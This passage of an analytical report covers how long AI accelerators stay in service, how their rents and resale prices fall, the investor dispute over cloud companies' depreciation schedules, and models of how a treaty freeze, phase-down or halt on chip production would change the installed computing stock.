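Estimates of the gap between generations therefore vary widely. Morgan Stanley estimates that the GB300 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per watt as the H100. Nvidia advertises up to 50 times the H100 generation's output per megawatt, but that is the manufacturer's best case, for the DeepSeek-R1 model running on Nvidia's newest software. An owner whose customers run smaller or older models would gain much less from replacing H100s.

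### From frontier training to other work

A chip that is too slow for the largest training runs can still do many other jobs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends H100s or B200s for training models with 70 billion parameters or more. It calls the 80-gigabyte A100 cost-effective for fine-tuning (further training) models with 7 billion parameters, and lists the V100 for fine-tuning small models. Google runs several generations of TPU side by side, and *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* describes how Google's scheduling software assigns each job to the type of chip it requires.

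People in the industry often say that old training chips move to inference, the running of finished models for users. In Ma (2025), *What happens to old AI chips?*, analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro argue that for inference, a larger number of older chips can often do the work of the latest ones. They add that better software has raised the A100's performance to two or three times its launch level.

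Old chips are sometimes better used for training than for inference. *TIDE* (2026), a paper on speeding up inference, compared the H100 with AMD's older MI250. The H100 was 6.8 times as fast at inference but only 2.4 times as fast at training a small helper model, so the TIDE system gave the training to the older chips. SemiAnalysis likewise found in early 2026 that the newest racks were best for serving some large models, while H100s could still offer the best value for training.

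Older chips stay in use because their rents fall. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared three generations of chip serving a 70-billion-parameter model, using hourly rents of $0.42 for a V100, $1.50 for an A100 and $2.10 for an H100. At those rents, each new generation produced text only about 25% faster for the same cost per token, so a customer who could accept slightly slower text had little reason to avoid the old chips. Owners can keep a chip competitive by lowering its rent until the rent only covers the cost of running it.

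The V100 may be close to the point where it is no longer worth running in commercial data centers. Cao and colleagues' 128 second-hand V100s produced 1,512 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At the 88 cents per million tokens that one provider charged, each card would earn less than 4 cents an hour. Electricity at US prices would cost about a quarter of that, so the cards are worth running where space is free. But a hosting fee like the A100's 36 cents would be many times what each card earns.

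Running a smaller model can change the result. If the same cards served a model with 8 billion parameters at 10 cents per million tokens, each would earn about 63 cents an hour on jobs with long prompts, but only 6 cents on ordinary chatbot conversations. Whether an eight-year-old chip is worth running therefore depends on the type of work it does and how much it costs to run at a given site.

### Falling rents and resale prices

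SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract as $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023. By October 2025, SemiAnalysis's price for such a contract was $1.70, a fall of about 45%. An index that combines several kinds of contract fell by 57%, from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.84. People often cite a larger fall of almost 80%, from more than $8 in 2023 to $1.70, but this compares different kinds of contract. Zeoli's figure of more than $8 is for the summer of 2023, when chips were extremely scarce, and one-year contracts had never cost anything like that much. Even $1.70, the low point before rents rose again in 2026, was about four times the 40 cents an hour that Zeoli allows for running an H100.

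Second-hand prices have fallen much further. Cao and colleagues collected eBay listings and found that by March 2026 a 40-gigabyte A100 sold for about $1,900, down from $12,000 in 2020. A 16-gigabyte V100 sold for about $60, down from $215 in May 2024 and $10,000 at its launch in 2018. Whelan's model predicts this pattern, in which a machine loses value faster as its retirement approaches.

The A100's resale price looks too low for what the chip can earn. An A100 that rents continuously for $1.02 an hour and costs 41 cents an hour to run would clear more than $5,300 a year, nearly three times the resale price of the 40-gigabyte card. Diewert's *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes, and Interest Rates* shows that, under certain assumptions, rents and used-asset prices contain the same information, but the A100's rent and resale price plainly don't.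 The likely reason is that a card can't earn rent on its own. Its buyer also needs a server, a network, a powered space and customers, and much of the rent pays for those.

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) doubts that there are enough buyers for used chips. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* responds to Nvidia's argument that other owners can put old training chips to new uses. Kshirsagar argues that resale can support high prices only if the pool of buyers is large enough, new chips don't arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones, and rents show strong demand. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-center products a year, far more than the usual buyers of old chips could spend, and new generations arrive every 12 to 18 months. Running used accelerators takes power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly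 the same companies that are already trying to sell them.

Kshirsagar's case is weaker on rents. In December 2025 the A100 rented for $1.35 an hour and the H100 for $2.10. Kshirsagar describes these rents as operating cost plus a small margin, but doesn't give a figure for the cost. Zeoli estimates that running either chip cost about 40 cents an hour. Even if staff and repairs doubled that, the margin would be about 55 cents an hour on the A100 and $1.30 on the H100, which is not small.

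Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier. *Can you really run a GPU for 6 years?* (2025) reports that they found running costs far below rents even for five-year-old GPUs and considered a life of five to six years reasonable. They also expected resale values to stabilize after a sharp drop in the first year. The V100's fall from $215 to $60 in under two years contradicts that expectation but doesn't affect their point about running costs.

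The two sides disagree mainly about what an old chip is worth, which matters to investors and company accounts, and less about whether it will run. Kshirsagar accepts that old chips "will find buyers," but only at low prices. Low prices make it easier for universities and small companies to use the chips. Resale prices would reduce the installed stock only if they fell so low that owners preferred to scrap working chips. Given Kshirsagar's point about power, this could happen if newer chips filled every suitable data center, leaving no place to run a displaced A100.

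### Market value and computing power

Suppose one company bought 1,000 V100s in 2018 and another bought 1,000 A100s in 2020, both at launch prices. Suppose also that 1% of the chips fail permanently each year, a somewhat higher rate than on Delta, and that neither company replaces them. The table gives the value of the surviving chips at March 2026 prices and their computing power in H100-equivalents.

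| Fleet | Value when new | Value in March 2026 | Computing power when new | Computing power in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 V100s | $10 million | $55,000 | 126 | 117 |
| 1,000 A100s | $12 million | $1.8 million | 315 | 297 |

The V100s have lost more than 99% of their value and 7% of their computing power. The A100s have lost 85% and 6%.

The value of chips falls faster than their computing power because a buyer pays for the profit a chip will earn over its remaining life. That profit shrinks as rents fall toward the running cost and as retirement gets closer. Whelan compares this to a light bulb that shines at full power for exactly ten years. After nine years it is as bright as when it was new, but it has lost about nine-tenths of its value.

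Ordinary computers show the same gap. Dunn, Oliner and Sichel found that personal computers lose about half their remaining value each year. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Shapiro and Ramey, 2004) attributes most of the loss to the falling price of replacements. It attributes the next largest part to new software and networks that make old machines less productive even though they work as well as before.

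Official US figures understated the stock of computers because they gave older machines less weight as their value fell. Whelan recalculated the stock according to what the machines could still produce and found that in 1997 it was 24% larger than the official figure for storage devices, 44% larger for personal computers and 72% larger for mainframes. An estimate of the world's AI computing power that wrote accelerators down at the rate their prices fall would also be too low, and it would leave out almost all the computing power of a fleet of V100s.

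## The dispute over data-center depreciation schedules

Companies that own accelerators also mark down the chips' value every year in their published accounts. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the largest cloud companies of doing this too slowly. His accusation started the best-known public argument about how long AI chips last. But the argument is about accounting life, the period over which a company marks down a chip's value, and a chip can leave service before that period ends or run long after it.

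### One server on two schedules

Straight-line depreciation spreads a cost evenly. The company takes the price it paid, subtracts the resale value it expects at the end (the residual value), and divides by the number of years it expects to use the asset:

annual expense = (cost − residual value) / useful life

Suppose a company pays $360,000 for a server with eight accelerators and expects it to have no resale value when it is retired. The server earns $150,000 a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. These figures are invented, and a real server would earn less as it aged.

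| Schedule | Annual expense, years 1–3 | Annual profit, years 1–3 | Annual expense, years 4–6 | Annual profit, years 4–6 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $120,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $540,000 |
| Six years | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $540,000 |

The longer schedule triples the profit in each of the first three years and reduces it in each of the next three. Total profit and cash received over the six years are the same under both schedules. A company that buys more servers every year can keep reporting higher profits for a long time, because most of its servers are always less than three years old.

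Suppose the company retires the server after three years. Under the six-year schedule, half the cost, $180,000, is still on the books, and the company has to deduct all of it from profit at once. Total profit over the three years is then $90,000 on either schedule.

### What a useful life is meant to measure

In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article for investors on the website The Footnotes Analyst, Cooper (2026) explains that US and international accounting rules both define an asset's useful life as the period over which the reporting company expects to use it. Useful life isn't a physical property of the hardware, so two companies can correctly choose different lives for the same server.

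Residual value narrows the difference between three-year and six-year schedules. A company that planned to sell the $360,000 server for $144,000 after three years would record $72,000 a year in depreciation. A company that planned to run it for six years until it was worthless would record $60,000. The first plan depends on reselling the server for 40% of its purchase price. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) cites press reports that H100s sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year, so 40% is possible for that model, but the much lower prices of older chips make it a risky forecast.

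A company must write equipment down early only if it expects the equipment to bring in less than its remaining book value. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) describes the US test. The company adds up the cash it expects from using and disposing of the equipment, without discounting later years. If the total is below book value, the company writes the equipment down to its fair value, which is what a buyer would pay.

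Three years into its six-year schedule, the example server has a book value of $180,000. Even if a buyer might offer only $60,000, the company does not write the server down as long as it expects at least $180,000 from it over the remaining three years. Companies also usually apply this test to groups of assets, so strong earnings from some servers can offset weak earnings from others. The lack of a write-down is therefore poor evidence that old chips have kept their value.

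A write-down also does not mean that a chip is about to leave service. If the server could earn only $40,000 a year for three more years, the company would have to write it down but would still be better off keeping it on, unless the company had a more profitable use for the power.

### How five companies changed their schedules

Servers commonly had accounting lives of three or four years before the large cloud companies began to lengthen them. The table shows the changes since 2022 and their effect on first-year depreciation. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon's filings. The wording of the other companies' changes comes from Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* and *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. *The Useful Life Question*, by Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley,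 gives the figures for Alphabet and the dollar effect at Microsoft.

| Company | Start | Accounting life of servers | First-year effect on depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | From 4 to 5 years | $3.6 billion less |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | From 4 to 6 years | $3.7 billion less (forecast) |
| Alphabet | 2023 | From 4 to 6 years | $3.9 billion less |
| Amazon | January 2024 | From 5 to 6 years | $3.2 billion less |
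| Amazon | January 2025 | From 6 to 5 years for some servers | $1.4 billion more |
| Meta | January 2025 | From 4–5 to 5.5 years for most servers | $2.9 billion less |
| Oracle | In use in May 2026 | 6 years, after an earlier extension | – |

The five extensions with dollar figures together added about $17 billion to pre-tax profits in their first years. Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to better hardware, software and data-center designs. Microsoft said new software had made its servers more efficient to operate.

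In January 2025 Amazon shortened the estimated life of some servers because of the "increased pace of technology development," especially in AI, while Meta lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers. Parker considers this the most important evidence in the debate, because two companies with similar hardware and the same public information reached opposite conclusions in the same quarter, and their auditors accepted both. Parker concludes that the difference in reported profit came from the discretion managers have in making these estimates.

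The changes look less contradictory given where each company started. Amazon had been depreciating its servers over six years and Meta over no more than five. Afterward, Amazon used five or six years and Meta five and a half, which brought their schedules closer together. The companies also use their servers differently, since Amazon rents computing power to outsiders and Meta doesn't.

Amazon's filings through March 2026 and Microsoft's for the fiscal year that ended in June show no further change to server lives. In July, however, Microsoft lengthened the accounting life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25, CFO Dive reported. The effect on profit was minimal, but the change moved some future leases into a category that companies leave out of capital spending. Microsoft's forecast of capital spending for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its investment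 plans had not changed. Anyone estimating chip purchases from capital spending could have mistaken the lower forecast for a cutback.

### Burry's estimate

Burry argued that the large companies replace AI hardware every two to three years and should depreciate it at that pace. On this basis, he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In 2028, by his estimate, Oracle would overstate its profits by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era."

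Burry stood to gain if other investors agreed with him, because he was betting against the AI boom (Roytburg, 2025, *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*). His most prominent supporter in that article, Jim Morrow of Callodine Capital, owned no technology shares and would also benefit if they fell. Neither investor was a neutral judge of the estimate, though their interests don't make it wrong.

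Burry's $176 billion is easy to reproduce from the assumed life of a server. The owner records a sixth of the server's price as an expense each year on a six-year schedule, or a third on a three-year schedule. If three years is the right life, the longer schedule understates the annual expense by a sixth of the price for the first three years. Burry's total averages $59 billion a year, which corresponds to about $350 billion of equipment less than three years old. Microsoft and Alphabet alone planned to spend at least $370 billion in 2026, although some of that pays for buildings and power supplies. The understatement could therefore easily be larger than Burry's figure if the three-year life is right.

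Roytburg also reports that The Economist had earlier done a similar calculation for a smaller fleet. It estimated that a three-year schedule would cut the combined annual pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year schedule would double that reduction. Both calculations show how much profit depends on the assumed life of the equipment, but neither provides evidence for the assumption.

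Burry's supporters mainly cited the speed of Nvidia's releases. Morrow argued that lengthening schedules made no sense when new chips were arriving every 12 to 18 months instead of every two years, and compared an old accelerator to a 2018 MacBook struggling with current video software. But faster releases don't necessarily mean that companies retire old chips sooner. While companies are expanding, most new chips go into new data centers and the old ones stay where they are.

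Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, put the economic life of a GPU at only one to two years. He knew that H100s were still in demand after three years, but attributed this to AI companies selling computing below cost with investors' money. If that money ran out, rents for old chips would fall. But at the September 2026 rents and running costs given earlier, the price of even the cheapest A100 contracts would have to fall by 60% before an owner with spare power saved money by switching the chips off.

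### Replies from the industry

Nvidia answered that its customers consistently use schedules of four to six years, based on how long they have seen the chips last and how heavily they use them. The company had an interest in saying so, because a chip that lasts only two years is worth less to a buyer. Its evidence was also partly circular, since Burry's accusation was that those same schedules were too long. Records of chip use and retirement could refute the accusation, but they belong to the customers.

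CoreWeave borrows money to buy the GPUs it rents out, so it depends even more than Nvidia does on GPUs having long lives. Its best evidence that they do is a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, when the model will be nine years old. This is better evidence than a depreciation schedule because a customer has committed money. But the contract covers only CoreWeave's own chips, and an A100 can still have a customer in 2029 without having earned a good return on its purchase price.

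Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took the industry's side again on November 18, 2026, at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft had given much the same reason for moving to a six-year depreciation schedule in 2022, which raised its profits. The claim is plausible, because better software has made the A100 much faster since its launch. But better software speeds up new chips too, and an old chip can become more productive yet earn its owner less because rents have fallen.

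### Reasonable lives and a poor method

By September 2026, Cooper had concluded that the schedules were reasonable and that the critics had focused on the wrong issue. Companies with different plans for replacing equipment can justifiably assume different useful lives. They also have a reason to be realistic, because if they assume too long a life, they must record higher depreciation later or a loss when they retire the equipment early.

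In the last quarter of 2024, Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Unlike a change to the depreciation schedule, this charge reflects a decision to take machines out of use. The machines were probably not recent AI servers, since Amazon said more than a year later that it had never retired an A100 server.

Fear of such charges restrains companies less than one might expect, because the extra profit comes first and the loss comes years later, possibly under different managers. Cooper also concedes that companies may leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors.

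Cooper's first criticism of the method is that US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, whereas international rules do when a part accounts for a significant share of the cost. Suppose that an AI data center has $60 million of accelerators that will last four years and $40 million of power and cooling equipment that will last 12. Separate schedules give an expense of $18.3 million a year for the first four years, but a single schedule using the cost-weighted average life of 7.2 years gives only $13.9 million. Early profits then look too high even though the company estimated every life correctly. Cooper accepts that early depreciation of AI equipment may be too low for this reason, so Burry could be partly right about the direction of the error even if there was no fraud.

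The second fault arises when a company changes its schedule, because it applies the new useful life only to future charges. On a four-year schedule, the company charges $90,000 a year for the $360,000 server, leaving $180,000 after two years. If it then extends the server's total life to six years, it spreads that $180,000 over the remaining four and charges $45,000 a year, less than the $60,000 it would have charged on a six-year schedule from the start. The extension therefore raises profits by more than the longer life alone would justify, and an investor comparing one year with the next can mistake the increase for an improvement in the business.

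A simpler remedy might be to stop using the straight-line method, which charges the same amount each year. Large cloud companies use it by convention, but US rules allow any systematic and rational method, as the National Law Review article points out. A schedule that charges more in the early years could match a chip's falling earnings without the assumption that the chip stops working after three years.

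### Working chips and good investments

In late November 2026, Rajgopal, an accounting professor, took a position between the two camps. He used public data to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips, choosing Meta because it had disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals. Meta's numbers are also easier to interpret because it doesn't rent out computing power.

Rajgopal separates three questions that the dispute had mixed together: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with competitors, and whether its investment earns more than the cost of raising the money. Old chips that still work don't settle any of these questions. Rajgopal writes that they "do not prove the accounting is right," and they don't prove that buying them was a good idea either. Replacing chips quickly also doesn't prove that the old ones lost their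 value.

Part of the confusion comes from measuring a chip's value in different ways. Accountants start from the purchase price, dealers look at the current resale price, and engineers planning a data center may consider what the same computing power would cost new. For a company like Meta, which uses its chips to rank advertisements, the relevant measure may be what the chips earn inside the business, which outsiders can't see. Rajgopal notes that when computing gets cheaper quickly, the replacement cost can fall far below book value.

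Replacement cost falls now because factories keep producing better chips in large numbers. If governments halted production under a flow cap, the same computing power might cost more each year, and a company's old accelerators could be worth more than its accounts showed.

### What the accounts can tell a treaty's inspectors

Burry could be right about profits even if the chips run for eight years. Suppose the $360,000 server's earnings after running costs fall from $180,000 in its first year to $15,000 in its eighth, and total $600,000. The table shows the profit its owner would report under three depreciation schedules, the last of which spreads the server's cost in proportion to each year's earnings.

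| Schedule | Profit, years 1–3 | Profit, years 4–6 | Profit, years 7–8 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $40,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Six years | $220,000 | −$20,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| In proportion to earnings | $160,000 | $64,000 | $16,000 | $240,000 |

The table is based on yearly earnings of $180,000, $130,000, $90,000, $70,000, $50,000, $40,000, $25,000 and $15,000. On the six-year schedule, early profits are more than a third higher than if the company matched the server's cost to its earnings. The US test never requires a write-down, because the remaining earnings always exceed the book value. An investor who bought shares because of the first three years' profits would have a reason to complain. But the server covers its running costs every year, so an owner with spare power keeps it on for all eight years, and it contributes the same amount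 to the installed stock under any depreciation schedule.

A treaty's governing council could not safely base a replacement quota on companies' accounts. Amazon raised the server life it uses in its accounts from four years in 2021 to six in 2024. A quota based on that figure would have fallen by a third, even if Amazon was retiring servers as fast as before.

Companies also record no depreciation on equipment until they put it into service. Before then, they record it as construction in progress. The National Law Review article put the large cloud companies' construction in progress at more than $100 billion in late 2025, including unfinished data centers. Oracle's rose from $16.5 billion in May 2025 to $40 billion a year later. Some of this money has bought servers that are not yet running. If chip production halted, these servers would still add to the installed stock as companies installed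 them.

If investors came to accept Burry's view, the first effect would be that companies that found it harder to raise money ordered fewer new accelerators, much as they would under a flow cap. Their existing chips would remain, and owners would have less reason to remove them because fewer new chips would need the same power. Even if a cloud company went bankrupt, a new owner could buy its chips at a low price and keep them running, with the same running costs as before.

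Records of actual retirements would be much more useful than schedules. In a shorter Forbes version of the Meta analysis, Rajgopal calls for a fleet table that investors can audit. If the table listed how many accelerators of each model a company bought, still ran and retired each year, inspectors could calculate retirement rates directly. Amazon's $920 million charge shows that some equipment left service early, but nobody can calculate a retirement rate from it without a count of machines.

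Even those rates might not hold if production halted. Amazon shortened its schedule in 2025 because technology was advancing faster, and a halt would largely remove that reason.

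## How fast a production limit reduces the installed stock

The effect of any production limit on total computing power follows from one identity:

change in installed stock = production − retirements

A production limit does not control when owners retire their chips. For now, we assume that owners continue to retire chips as they did before the limit, although scarcity would give them reason to keep chips longer.

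Two simple models describe how chips retire. In the first, a constant fraction of the stock, δ (delta), retires each year, and old chips are no more likely to retire than new ones. In the second, every chip works for exactly L years and then retires. In both models, the stock settles at a long-run level if factories produce a constant amount P every year.

With a constant rate, annual retirements are δ times the stock S. If they are smaller than P, the stock grows, and retirements grow with it until the two are equal. At that point δS = P, so

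S = P / δ

With a fixed life, the chips in service are the ones that factories made in the last L years, so

S = P × L

If production stayed at 10 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would settle at 33 million with δ = 0.3 and at 60 million with L = 6. These levels don't depend on the size of the stock when the cap began.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its estimates of chip sales, puts the typical life of an Nvidia data-center GPU at three to six years, so L = 3 and L = 6 cover that range. The rate of 0.3 comes from the Titan supercomputer and is much too high for breakdowns alone. The rate of 0.01 is close to the breakdown rate on NCSA's Delta cluster and applies if owners never switch off a working chip. These rates are continuous, so the losses apply to a shrinking total and a rate of 0.3 removes 26% of the stock in a year.

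### The size of the stock and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the computing power of all accelerators sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using data that covered only part of the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gave a total of about 20 million for the end of 2025.

Both figures are running totals of sales, and neither subtracts retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service and that retirements have probably had little effect on the total. The database also leaves out smaller chip designers. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and individual estimates can change substantially. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about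 2.5 million to 1.4 million after new information from Amazon, according to its *Changelog*.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power factories add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

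These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that the total sold would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The company totals in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, add up to 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, or 26% a quarter, the four quarters of 2026 would add about 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million, or 33 million in all. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of its recent findings, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year; the same growth in 2026 would give a total of 52 million. By the end of 2026, factories would be producing about 49 million H100-equivalents a year.

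### Why most of the stock is young

When production grows 2.5 times a year, the last 12 months account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold. The year before accounts for 24%, the year before that for 10%, and all earlier years together for 6%. Half of the total is less than nine months old.

Growth in 2023 was even faster, so the real stock contains even less old hardware than this. In the quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Nvidia's and Google's sales for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is 3% of the 53 million estimated for the end of 2026. If all those chips stopped working, the world would lose about as much computing power as factories now add in two weeks.

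The size of the stock relative to current production also follows from the growth rate. Let g be the factor by which production grows each year, and P the current annual rate. Chips that are now a years old came out of the factories when the rate was P/gᵃ. Adding up all ages from zero to L gives the stock under a fixed life:

S = P × (1 − 1/gᴸ) / ln g

Under a constant rate of loss, only a fraction of each age group survives, and the sum becomes

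S = P / (ln g + δ)

If production grows 2.5-fold each year (g = 2.5, ln g = 0.916) and every chip lasts L years, the installed stock equals 1.02 years of current production when L is 3 and 1.09 years when L is 6. If chips instead leave the stock at a constant annual rate δ, it equals 0.82 years of current production when δ is 0.3 and 1.08 years when δ is 0.01.

The same formulas show when Epoch AI is right to ignore retirements. If chips last exactly six years, only 0.4% of the computing power ever sold is gone. If they last three years, 6% is gone. At a loss rate of 0.3, a quarter would be gone, and the running total of sales would overstate the stock by a third.

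### What a freeze would do

The results in the tables below are original calculations from these formulas, not forecasts by Epoch AI. They assume that production grew 2.5-fold every year until the limit took effect.

| Retirement | Stock when the limit begins | Long-run stock under a freeze | Increase | Production that would hold the stock at its starting level in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
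| L = 3 | 1.02 P | 3 P | 2.9 times | 34% of P |
| L = 6 | 1.09 P | 6 P | 5.5 times | 18% of P |
| δ = 0.3 | 0.82 P | 3.33 P | 4.1 times | 25% of P |
| δ = 0.01 | 1.08 P | 100 P | 93 times | 1.1% of P |

The stock grows so much under a freeze because one year of production at the frozen rate is about as large as the whole stock when the freeze begins. If the freeze began at the end of 2026 and chips lasted six years, the stock would rise from about 53 million H100-equivalents to more than 290 million by the end of 2032, then level off. If chips lasted only three years, the stock would still almost triple.

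The 93-fold increase in the last row would take centuries. But with losses of 1% a year, the stock would still grow to about ten times its starting size after ten years of a freeze, a period long enough to matter to any treaty.

Epoch AI similarly notes that the stock could keep growing for years even if companies stopped raising their computing budgets. Flat budgets would allow more growth than freezing annual production at its current level in H100-equivalents, because each dollar buys more computing power every year.

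The drafters of a freeze would have to choose a base period. "Present production" could mean the rate on the day of signature or the total for the previous 12 months. When production grows this fast, the 12-month total is 65% of the current annual rate. If chips last six years, the stock would grow by a factor of 3.6 under a freeze at the lower figure, instead of 5.5.

The increases depend on the growth rate but not on the size of the stock, so errors in Epoch AI's totals matter less here than errors in its trend. If production had been doubling every year, a freeze with L = 6 would multiply the stock by 4.2. If production had been growing 3.3-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2022, the same freeze would multiply the stock by 7.2.

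### How far production would have to fall

The last column of the table comes from setting production equal to long-run retirements, which are δ × S with a constant loss rate and S / L with a fixed life. A fixed life of six years gives 1.09 P / 6, or 18% of P.

An 82% cut from the estimated production rate for the end of 2026 would leave about 9 million H100-equivalents a year, which is the rate factories reached around the beginning of 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly table. With 1% annual losses, production would have to fall to its level in early 2023.

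Even a cut to 18% would let the stock grow at first. If every chip lasts six years, the chips that retire in the first year of the cap date from six years earlier, and their computing power equals less than 1% of current annual production. New chips would therefore add more computing power than retirements removed for about four years, and the stock would rise to 1.5 times its starting level. It would then fall quickly as owners retired the large cohorts made in the last years before the cap, returning to its starting level six years after the cap began. To prevent any increase, a council would have to begin by nearly halting production.

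The constant-rate model doesn't produce this bulge because it gives a six-month-old chip the same chance of being retired as a five-year-old one. If owners mostly retire chips because of age, the model predicts far too many early retirements for a stock this young.

### What a halt would do

A halt removes production from the identity, and the stock shrinks by whatever retires. With a fixed life, the chips still running after t years are those that were younger than L − t when the halt began. As a share of the starting stock, they amount to

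(1 − 1/gᴸ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − 1/gᴸ)

If every chip lasts six years, the original chips still in service three years after the limit begins are those that were less than three years old when it began. They made up 93.6% of all the computing power sold and 94% of the stock in service at that time. If chips are instead lost at a constant yearly rate δ, the share remaining after t years is e^(−δt), or 41% after three years if δ is 0.3.

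| Years after a halt | L = 3 | L = 6 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% | 55% | 98% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% | 41% | 97% |
| 4 | 0% | 84% | 30% | 96% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 22% | 95% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 94% |

For the first three years, the installed stock would be nearly the same whether chips lasted six years or almost indefinitely, so governments watching it could hardly tell which case applied. The two cases diverge in the sixth year, when 60% of the original computing power would disappear if every chip stopped working at six years.

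Real chips would stop running at different ages. If their lifetimes were spread evenly between four and eight years, with the same average of six, 90% of the stock would remain after three years, 50% after five, 27% after six and none after eight. The spread makes the decline more gradual and moves some of the loss to earlier years, but about three-quarters of the computing power would still remain after four years.

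L = 3 and δ = 0.3 also give very different results, although both represent short-lived hardware. A rate of 0.3 implies an average life of 3.3 years, but some chips last much longer than the average, so a sixth of the stock remains after six years. Anyone designing a treaty that relied on chips disappearing would need to know how widely chip lifetimes vary as well as their average.

### Phasing production down

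A phase-down falls between the two. The one considered here uses the schedule from the reservoir example, in which production drops to 80% of its starting rate in the first year, then to 60%, 40%, 20% and, in the fifth year, zero. The table compares the stock after five years under each kind of limit.

| Retirement | Freeze | Phase-down | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 3 | 2.9 times the starting stock | 0.6 | 0 |
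| L = 6 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| δ = 0.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| δ = 0.01 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.95 |

Over its first four years, the phase-down lets factories produce, in total, twice their starting annual output, or nearly twice the original stock. If chips last six years, total computing power peaks in the fourth year at about 2.7 times its starting level. It doesn't fall below that starting level until the eighth year, three years after the last factory has stopped. The stock falls below its starting level by the end of the fifth year only if chips last three years.

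The same schedule cut the water level by almost half in the reservoir example, where inflow had been steady and a fifth of the water left each year. The AI chip industry has been growing so fast that, under a schedule suited to a mature industry, the stock of chips would more than double before it started to fall.

### Delay and stockpiling

Negotiators usually give an industry time to adjust before a treaty takes effect. If production kept growing at its recent pace, six months' notice would raise the stock when the cap begins by 58%, and a year's notice would multiply it by 2.5.

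A later halt would take a long time to undo that growth. Once the stock is 2.5 times its earlier size, retirements have to remove 60% of it to bring it back. That takes almost five and a half years with six-year lives, about three years if δ is 0.3, and 92 years with losses of 1% a year. With six-year lives, the stock after a year of an immediate freeze is 1.9 times its original size, compared with 2.5 times on the day a halt delayed by a year begins. The freeze gives a smaller stock for roughly the first year and a half, but the halt gives a smaller one in the long run.

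Companies might also rush to produce and buy extra chips before a cap. Chips from the last 12 months make up about 60% of the stock, so producing 20% more than planned in the year before the cap would raise the starting stock by about 12%. Factories may be unable to increase production even that much. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, and the memory's three main makers were already unable to meet demand. One buyer can still stockpile by outbidding others, but this doesn't increase the world total.

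US export controls are the closest thing to a test. Nvidia sold China two reduced versions of the H100: the H800, which the US government banned in October 2023, and later the H20, which it banned in April 2025. In Epoch AI's table, H800 sales rose from about 7,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, and H20 sales rose from 139,000 in early 2024 to 362,000 in the quarter before the ban.

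Epoch AI's estimates can't confirm that Chinese buyers stockpiled the H800, although the rise in sales looks like stockpiling. Nvidia doesn't publish sales for each model, so Epoch AI divides the company's revenue among them using approximate shares for China. A surge in total sales would therefore raise the H800 estimates even if Chinese buyers had done nothing unusual. Estimated sales of the H100, which buyers outside China had no reason to hoard, also more than quadrupled between the first and third quarters of 2023.

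Under a worldwide cap, ordinary growth in production during the notice period would probably add more chips than any rush to produce them before the cap took effect. Governments could deal with both by counting chips made after the announcement against the first quotas. Basing a freeze on output in a past period would give factories no reason to inflate their figures before the agreement was signed.

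### Chips that have left the factory but are not yet running

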